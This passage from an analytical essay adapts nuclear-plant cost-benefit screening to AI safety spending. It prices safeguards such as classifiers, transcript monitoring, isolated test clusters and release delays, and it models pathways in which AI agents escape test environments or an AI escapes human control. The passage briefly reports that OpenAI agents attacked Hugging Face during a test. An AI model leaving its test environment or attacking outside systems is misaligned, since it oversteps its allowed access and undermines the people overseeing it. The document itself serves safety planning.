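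Suppose the only safeguard on sale costs $25 million and works as well as the formula predicts. It would avert $28.6 million, for a net gain of $3.6 million. A screen with a 37% limit would reject it, and the company would lose that gain because the ideal $10 million version isn't for sale. An indivisible $30 million safeguard that removed the whole $40 million risk would have a larger net gain of $10 million.

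The screen should still use the pathway limit. The 37% rule is more useful as a prompt to check whether a smaller purchase would do better. A company has good reason to check if it plans to spend $25 million on something it could buy in smaller amounts, such as hours of human review.

### Tests and research

The value of an evaluation depends on the decisions it might change, so that value can't exceed what the company would gain from a perfect evaluation. Decision theorists call this limit the value of perfect information.

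Suppose releasing a model would gain $200 million if it is safe and lose $3 billion if it is dangerous, while holding it back would gain and lose nothing. These figures cover everyone affected. If the chance of danger is 5%, releasing the model without a test is worth

95% × $200 million − 5% × $3 billion = $40 million

This is better than nothing, so the company would release it. A perfect test would let the company release the model only if it was safe, which is worth

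95% × $200 million = $190 million

The test is worth at most $150 million, the expected harm from release, because its only benefit is preventing that harm.

At a 10% chance of danger, releasing the model without a test is worth

90% × $200 million − 10% × $3 billion = −$120 million

Without a test, the company should now hold the model back, which is worth nothing. A perfect test would let it release the model in the 90% of cases where the model is safe, so the test is worth $180 million.

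The test's benefit is the safe release that the company would otherwise have given up. The test averts no harm, because the company would not release the model without a test. The $300 million of expected harm from release at this probability is therefore the wrong limit. A $250 million test would pass under that limit, even though it would lose at least $70 million.

If p is the probability of danger, the value of a perfect test is the smaller of two amounts:

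p × $3 billion

(1 − p) × $200 million

| Chance of danger | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | $30 million |
| 5% | Release | $150 million |
| 6.25% | Either | $187.5 million |
| 10% | Hold back | $180 million |
| 50% | Hold back | $100 million |

The value is highest at 6.25%, where the company has no reason to prefer either choice, so no test of this one decision can be worth more than $187.5 million, whatever the probability of danger. This limit is helpful for AI because experts disagree widely about probabilities. An analyst who can defend upper limits on the gain and the loss can reject a $200 million test without estimating the probability.

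That ceiling depends on the company making the better choice when it has no test. Suppose competition would push it to release the model even at a 10% chance of danger. A perfect test that the company would act on is then worth $300 million, because it would prevent a release that would otherwise go ahead. Analysts should base the no-test default on what the company would actually do. If the company would also ignore a bad result, the test has no value for this decision.

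Real tests are worth less than perfect ones. Suppose a test detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. At a 10% chance of danger, releasing only the models that pass is worth

90% × 90% × $200 million − 10% × 20% × $3 billion = $102 million

A $150 million version of this test would pass the screen but fail the full analysis.

A test can be worth more than these figures if it also shows how to fix the problem. Suppose a dangerous model could be made safe for $50 million, but only after a test had identified the fault. At a 5% chance of danger, the company would gain $200 million from a safe model and $150 million from a repaired one:

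95% × $200 million + 5% × $150 million = $197.5 million

The default is still worth $40 million, so the limit rises from $150 million to $157.5 million. If the company could make the same repair without a test, the limit would instead fall to $47.5 million. The company could repair every model for a guaranteed gain of $150 million, and a perfect test would add only the savings from avoiding unnecessary repairs.

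Research often informs many decisions, and its limit should include all of them. A $1 billion programme to develop a reliable test would fail the screen if the company used the test for only one release that had a 5% chance of being dangerous. If ten similar releases depended on the test, the limit would be $1.5 billion before discounting, and the programme would pass.

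## Minimum costs and a complete screen for an AI release

A measure's minimum cost is usually easier to find than the limit on the harm it could avert, because analysts don't have to price the whole measure. If one part already costs more than the limit, and no other part saves money, they don't need to price the rest.

The Nuclear Energy Institute asks analysts to estimate each measure's cost only in enough detail to judge whether the measure could be worthwhile. They can count a single component they are sure of, use the cost of a similar measure elsewhere, or add up the main items and leave out the doubtful ones.

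### Counting one component

Human review suits this method because reviewers' wages make up most of its cost. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic monitors the AI agents that work inside the company. Each week a monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts for further checks, and about 50 of them go to a person.

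Suppose someone proposes that people read all 100,000. At ten minutes each, that would take about 16,700 hours a week, the full-time work of 417 people. If each reader costs $200,000 a year, the wages come to $83 million. (The reading time and the wage are invented.)

A minimum cost should use lower values than these. At five minutes per transcript and $100,000 per reader, wages fall to about $21 million. The proposal would fail the screen with a $15 million limit but pass with a $50 million one, although it would probably cost well over both. The analyst can leave out software, training and office space in either case.

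A minimum cost that covers only a small part of a measure's total cost will rarely rule the measure out. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project that nine AI agents carried out for roughly $18,000 in computing. That figure would be a reasonable minimum cost for repeating the project, since it leaves out the people who chose the problem and checked the results. But almost any limit on the harm the project could avert would be higher than that, so the project would pass the screen.

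The component must also be extra spending. If a company would have hired the readers or rented the computers anyway, only spending beyond that counts as a cost of the measure.

### Past prices and doubtful items

Nuclear analysts may take the cost of a hardware change from other plants' estimates for similar changes. Inflation makes an old hardware price too low, which is a safe error when estimating a minimum cost. But an old price for an AI safeguard can be far too high, because a better design may cost a small fraction of the original.

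Anthropic's classifiers are the best-documented case. These are smaller AI models that check conversations for attempts to get dangerous information, mainly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version increased the computing needed to run the guarded model by 23.7%, calculated from the average length of 1,000 real exchanges with users.

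A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared that design with three successors. The middle column of results shows how many attacks got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the first design | Serious failures per 1,000 attack queries | User queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
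| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a combined check | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A classifier that read questions and answers together made it harder to disguise a request, but it used 50% more compute. Cunningham and colleagues then added a first classifier that used less compute. It screened all traffic and passed only about 10% to the more demanding one. In the last design, they replaced the first classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the guarded model has already produced. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic.

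Taking 3.5% of the original 23.7% gives an overhead of about 0.8%. This fits with Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which gives a figure of roughly 1% for one of the company's larger models. The same classifier would presumably add a higher percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on running its model (an invented figure). The 2025 design would cost $237 million a year and the 2026 design about $10 million. An analyst with a $100 million limit who used the older figure as a minimum cost would have rejected a safeguard that, a year later, would cost about a tenth of the limit.

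Part of the saving came from general progress in AI. A newer model and other engineering improvements cut the cost of the expensive classifier by a factor of three, before any saving from the two-stage design. Similar progress will probably reduce the cost of other software safeguards.

Running a probe can cost almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one open-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. A safer minimum cost would count only work that better engineering is unlikely to remove, such as testing. The final design went through about 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, which would cost $85,000 at a hypothetical $50 an hour.

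It is less certain that the final, cheaper system is also stronger than the first. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. If it were no better than the first, and every attempt were equally likely to expose a failure, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one. The screen doesn't depend on which system is stronger, because it assumes that every safeguard works perfectly.

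Wrongly refused questions are an example of a doubtful cost. *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's own summary of the first version, reports an increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. An analyst should leave refusals out of the minimum cost, or include only the part clearly due to the classifier.

Some safeguards remain expensive. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, notes that OpenAI monitors its model Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the deployed model uses tools, and that OpenAI reports a "significant compute cost". A screen needs a figure, and to estimate one an analyst would need at least the size of the monitoring model and the amount of traffic it reads.

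### Staff, computing and security

Company-wide spending figures are hard to use. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one July week went to safety. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI. The company called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally.

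The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Taking 6% of that ($537 million) doesn't give Anthropic's spending on safety, because the $8.95 billion includes the cost of serving customers and the 6% applies only to research. The $537 million also leaves out salaries, and safety research often needs less computing than training a new model.

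Even an accurate total would not give the cost of any one measure. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in its draft prospectus, but warned that this research competes with model development for computing, money and skilled people. If researchers are the scarce resource, a safeguard that takes ten of them away from other safety work costs more than their salaries. The analyst can leave out that extra cost because it is hard to estimate and omitting it only helps the safeguard pass.

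For security measures, hardware may be the easiest component to count. Suppose a company wants to test its models on an isolated cluster, a separate set of computers with no connection to the internet or its other systems. Renting 10,000 chips for a year at $2.30 an hour each would cost

10,000 × $2.30 × 8,760 hours = about $200 million

The number of chips and the price in this example are invented. The analyst can leave the building, the guards and the engineers out of the minimum cost. But if the company would need 8,000 chips for the same tests anyway, the isolated cluster adds only 2,000, and its minimum cost falls to about $40 million.

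### What a delay costs

Delay is often the most expensive safety measure, but developers sometimes choose it. OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns.

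A developer can lose a lot of revenue this way. Anthropic's draft prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to stay competitive. But lost revenue is a poor measure of the loss to society, because much of the money goes to another company.

Suppose a developer delays a model for six months, and its customers use a rival's slightly worse model in the meantime. (These figures are invented.)

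| Over six months | New model | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| Value to customers | $15 billion | $12 billion |
| Price customers pay | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| Cost of running the model | $4 billion | $4 billion |

The developer loses $10 billion in revenue but only $6 billion in profit, since it avoids the running costs. The rival gains $5 billion in profit. Customers would have received $5 billion more in value than they paid, and now receive $3 billion more, so they lose $2 billion. The loss to society is

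$6 billion + $2 billion − $5 billion = $3 billion

Because both models cost the same to run, this is the difference between $15 billion and $12 billion. The analyst therefore needs a low estimate of how much more the new model is worth to its users than what they would use instead. If the rival's model is nearly as good, the delay may cost society very little, even if it costs the developer a lot.

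Customers seem to respond to small differences in quality. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a period when its models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others. Revenue still rose 45% to $16.8 billion.

The calculation changes if every developer delays together. Customers would have to use older models, so the loss in value could be larger than $3 billion. The harm averted could be larger too, because attackers could not use a rival's new model instead. The minimum cost for one company's delay therefore may not be right for an industry-wide pause.

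Delaying a release can also save money. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing that the company might discover capabilities only after release and have to withdraw, retrain or modify models "at significant expense". If a delay might avoid that expense, the analyst should add a high estimate of the saving to the limit.

### A complete screen

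Suppose a company is about to release a model that it expects to replace after a year. (Every figure in this example is invented.) Its analysts count losses to everyone and assume the company's existing safeguards are in place. They ignore the possibility that attackers might switch to a rival's model. For each harm, they set upper limits on its probability and size over the year.

| Pathway | Probability | Harm | Limit |
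|---|---|---|---|
| A customer gets help with a major cyberattack | 20% | $2 billion | $400 million |
| A customer gets help with a biological attack | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| Agents leave a test environment and do damage | 50% | $100 million | $50 million |
| Total | | | $1.45 billion |

The biological attack accounts for 69% of the total even though it is the least likely of the three pathways, while escaping agents, the most likely to cause trouble, account for about 3%. Hacking by escaped agents is counted under escaping agents, so the cyberattack figure covers only attacks by customers.

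The analysts then compare five measures with these limits. For every measure except the delay, they use the pathway limit, which counts only the harm that the measure can affect.

| Measure | Minimum cost | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month delay | $3 billion | $1.45 billion | Rejected |
| Isolated test cluster | $200 million | $50 million | Rejected |
| Biology classifiers | $20 million | $1 billion | Passes |
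| Identity checks for cyber features | $30 million | $400 million | Passes |
| Better isolation of existing tests | $10 million | $50 million | Passes |

The delay costs more than twice all the harm it could avert. The cluster would have passed a comparison with the $1.45 billion total, but it can only affect agents under test, and three-quarters of its cost would be wasted even if it stopped every escape. (This assumes that the company would not otherwise have rented the chips.)

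The remaining three proceed to full analysis. At these limits, the biology classifiers would have to remove at least 2% of the biological risk to repay their minimum cost. The identity checks would have to remove 7.5% of the cyberattack risk, and the better isolation would have to remove 20% of the risk from escaping agents. If the true risks are lower than the limits, the required shares are higher.

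The one-year period matters most for the delay. If the company expected to sell the model for three years, and used the delay to fix a fault that would otherwise have lasted all three, the limit would be $4.35 billion before discounting, and the delay would pass.

### Adding a small chance of catastrophe

The list above has no entry for an AI system that escapes human control and kills people on a vast scale. Suppose the analysts now add a 0.01% chance that this release leads to 330 million deaths, about the population of the United States. At $10 million for each statistical life, the expected harm is

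0.01% × 330 million × $10 million = $330 billion

The screen had rejected the $3 billion delay because it left out one unlikely pathway. Including that pathway raises the total from $1.45 billion to $331.45 billion, so the delay passes easily.

The result survives much smaller probabilities.

| Chance of catastrophe | Added harm | New total | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1.45 billion | Rejected |
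| 1 in 10 million | $330 million | $1.78 billion | Rejected |
| 1 in 1 million | $3.3 billion | $4.75 billion | Passes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $330 billion | $331.45 billion | Passes |

To keep the rejection, the analysts would have to show that the chance is below about 1 in 2.1 million. By the rule of three, supporting that limit with a clean record would take more than six million comparable releases. The analysts might have another argument, such as that the model is far too weak to escape control, but test results alone could never be enough.

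A delay that passes the screen may still not be worthwhile. Counting only the catastrophe, the delay must lower its probability by about 1 in 1.1 million, a little under 1% of the assumed risk, to justify the $3 billion cost. Repairing a known fault during the six months could easily achieve that reduction, but waiting might only postpone the danger, so the full analysis has to include what the company would do with the time.

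The cluster is harder to judge because the decision depends on where the catastrophe could begin. If the system could escape control only after release, through the way customers use it, the cluster can't help. Its limit stays at $50 million, and the analysts should still reject it.

If the catastrophe could begin during a test, the limit must include that part of the $330 billion. The cluster needs another $150 million to pass:

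$150 million / $330 billion = about 1 in 2,200

So the cluster passes if tests account for even one part in 2,200 of the catastrophic risk, or a probability of about 1 in 22 million. Anyone who wants to reject it has to defend a lower figure, which would be difficult after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The attack is weak evidence about the probability of mass deaths, but it makes it hard to argue that escapes happen only after release.

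The analysts should therefore pass the cluster on to full analysis, where the natural comparison is with the $10 million improvement to existing tests. Suppose tests account for 1% of the catastrophic risk. The harm that begins in tests is then $3.35 billion, including the original $50 million. If the company improves the existing tests first and this removes 90% of the harm, $335 million remains and the $200 million cluster still passes. If it removes 95%, $167.5 million remains and the cluster fails.

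After the catastrophe is added, comparing a measure's cost with the total is almost useless, since hardly any measure costs $331 billion. Analysts can still use pathway limits to reject a measure, but only if they can defend the claim that it has no effect on the largest pathway. Whenever they add a pathway this large, they should check that claim for every measure they have rejected.

### What a reviewer should find on record

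To check the decision to reject the cluster, a reviewer needs more than the $200 million and $50 million figures. The reviewer also needs to know who rented the chips, which pathways the analysts considered and whether anyone looked for a cheaper version. A useful record of the original decision, before the catastrophe was added, might look like this.

| What to record | Entry for the isolated test cluster |
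|---|---|
| Baseline | Losses to everyone over one year, with existing safeguards in place |
| Sources | Test logs for the 50%, incident costs for the $100 million, a supplier's quote for the chips, and who chose each figure |
| Direction of each approximation | Probability and harm rounded up; chip price rounded down; building and staff left out |
| Reason for rejection | Minimum cost of $200 million against a limit of $50 million |
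| Pathways ruled out | Customer misuse, because the cluster is only for tests |
| Cheaper versions tried | Better isolation of existing tests for $10 million, which passed |

The most useful entry is probably whether each approximation was meant to be high or low. A reviewer often can't tell whether a harm estimate of $100 million is accurate, but can ask whether the analysts meant it as a high estimate. If it was their best guess, the rejection should be reconsidered. It should also be reconsidered if the minimum cost was actually the expected cost.

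Every rejected measure should have an entry, because totals alone can hide a false rejection. Under NEI 17-04, the Nuclear Energy Institute's 2019 guide for plants seeking a second licence renewal, applicants should record which criterion they used to drop each measure taken from other plants.

Under NEI 17-04, applicants should also keep a description of the current risk model, a list of its revisions and an explanation of the most important changes. They don't have to publish all this, but NRC staff must be able to inspect it. An AI developer could do the same, and would have an additional reason not to publish everything, since a list of rejected safeguards would show attackers where the gaps are.

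Someone outside the company still has to read the full record. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed independent evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. With that access, the evaluators could pick a few rejected measures at random and try to reverse the decisions.

### When to run the screen again

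A rejection can become outdated when the figures behind it change. Under NEI 17-04, an operator seeking to extend a plant's operation from 60 to 80 years doesn't need to repeat its SAMA analysis, but it must report any "new and significant" information.

The review has up to three stages. Analysts begin with measures that the plant analysed in full but never adopted, and add measures that looked worthwhile at similar plants. They use the latest risk model to estimate what share of the maximum benefit each measure could provide. If no measure reaches 50%, the review ends there.

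If a measure reaches 50%, the analysts update the data on population, property, evacuation and radioactive releases, and recalculate its monetary benefit. A measure that still reaches 50% goes on to a cost-benefit analysis. If the measure appears worthwhile, the operator must supplement the old analysis. A measure that had already reached 50% in the earlier analysis doesn't count as new.

The 50% figure comes partly from a legal standard. The NRC considers information significant if it gives a "seriously different picture" of a project's effects. To put a number on that standard, the Nuclear Energy Institute adopted a threshold the NRC had accepted in the licence renewal for Limerick.

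The 50% threshold also matches a common rule that equipment is important if the risk would at least double without it. If a perfectly reliable new system halved a plant's risk, switching it off would double the risk. Another common rule treats equipment as important if it is involved in as little as 0.5% of the risk. The Institute showed that this measure changes greatly with the assumed reliability of the new system, and chose the 50% threshold instead.

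A high threshold is defensible for a reactor because its design changes slowly, and the NRC's later experience confirmed its 1996 prediction that these reviews would not find major design changes worth making. AI developers should copy the practice of looking at measures from similar plants. The idea came from Limerick, where NRC staff asked why improvements identified at other plants since 1989 did not count as new information.

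The threshold is a poor fit for AI because it measures a share of the risk and ignores how large the risk is. In the invented screen, perfect biology classifiers could remove 69% of the original total. After the analysts add the catastrophe to that total, the same classifiers could remove only 0.3% of it. They would avert as much harm as before but no longer reach the threshold.

The opposite problem arises if every risk grows together. Suppose a safeguard costs $500 million and would remove 10% of the $1.45 billion total, or $145 million. If all the risks grow tenfold, the safeguard would avert $1.45 billion and be well worth its cost. But it would still remove only 10% of the total, so it would never be reconsidered under the 50% test.

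NEI 17-04 also tells applicants they need not reconsider measures whose cost exceeded the maximum benefit in the earlier analysis. This would be a serious mistake for an AI company. The six-month delay failed the screen for that reason, but adding one pathway reversed the result.

A better test is whether any change could reverse a rejection. For each rejected measure, analysts can record how much its limit would have to grow for it to pass. In the original screen, the delay would pass if its limit slightly more than doubled, and the cluster would pass if its limit quadrupled. Each would also pass if its cost fell by the same factor.

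Some of these margins could disappear within months. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier. If the harm from misuse grew at that rate, a limit would double about every three months, and a measure that cost four times its limit would pass after about six months. Revenue is only a rough guide to misuse, and some measures would cost more as revenue grew. But the computing overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell by a factor of about 24 in one year, so even a wide margin may not last until the next annual review.

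Analysts should also rerun the screen, even after release, whenever a model gains a dangerous capability, an incident contradicts an assumption, or someone finds a new pathway or a cheaper design.

A company may not always have time to recalculate every limit. Anthropic has acknowledged that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company short of time could multiply its old limits by a generous factor and check which measures it would still reject. In the original screen, a factor of five would raise the total to $7.25 billion and the cluster's limit to $250 million, so both rejected measures would go back for analysis.
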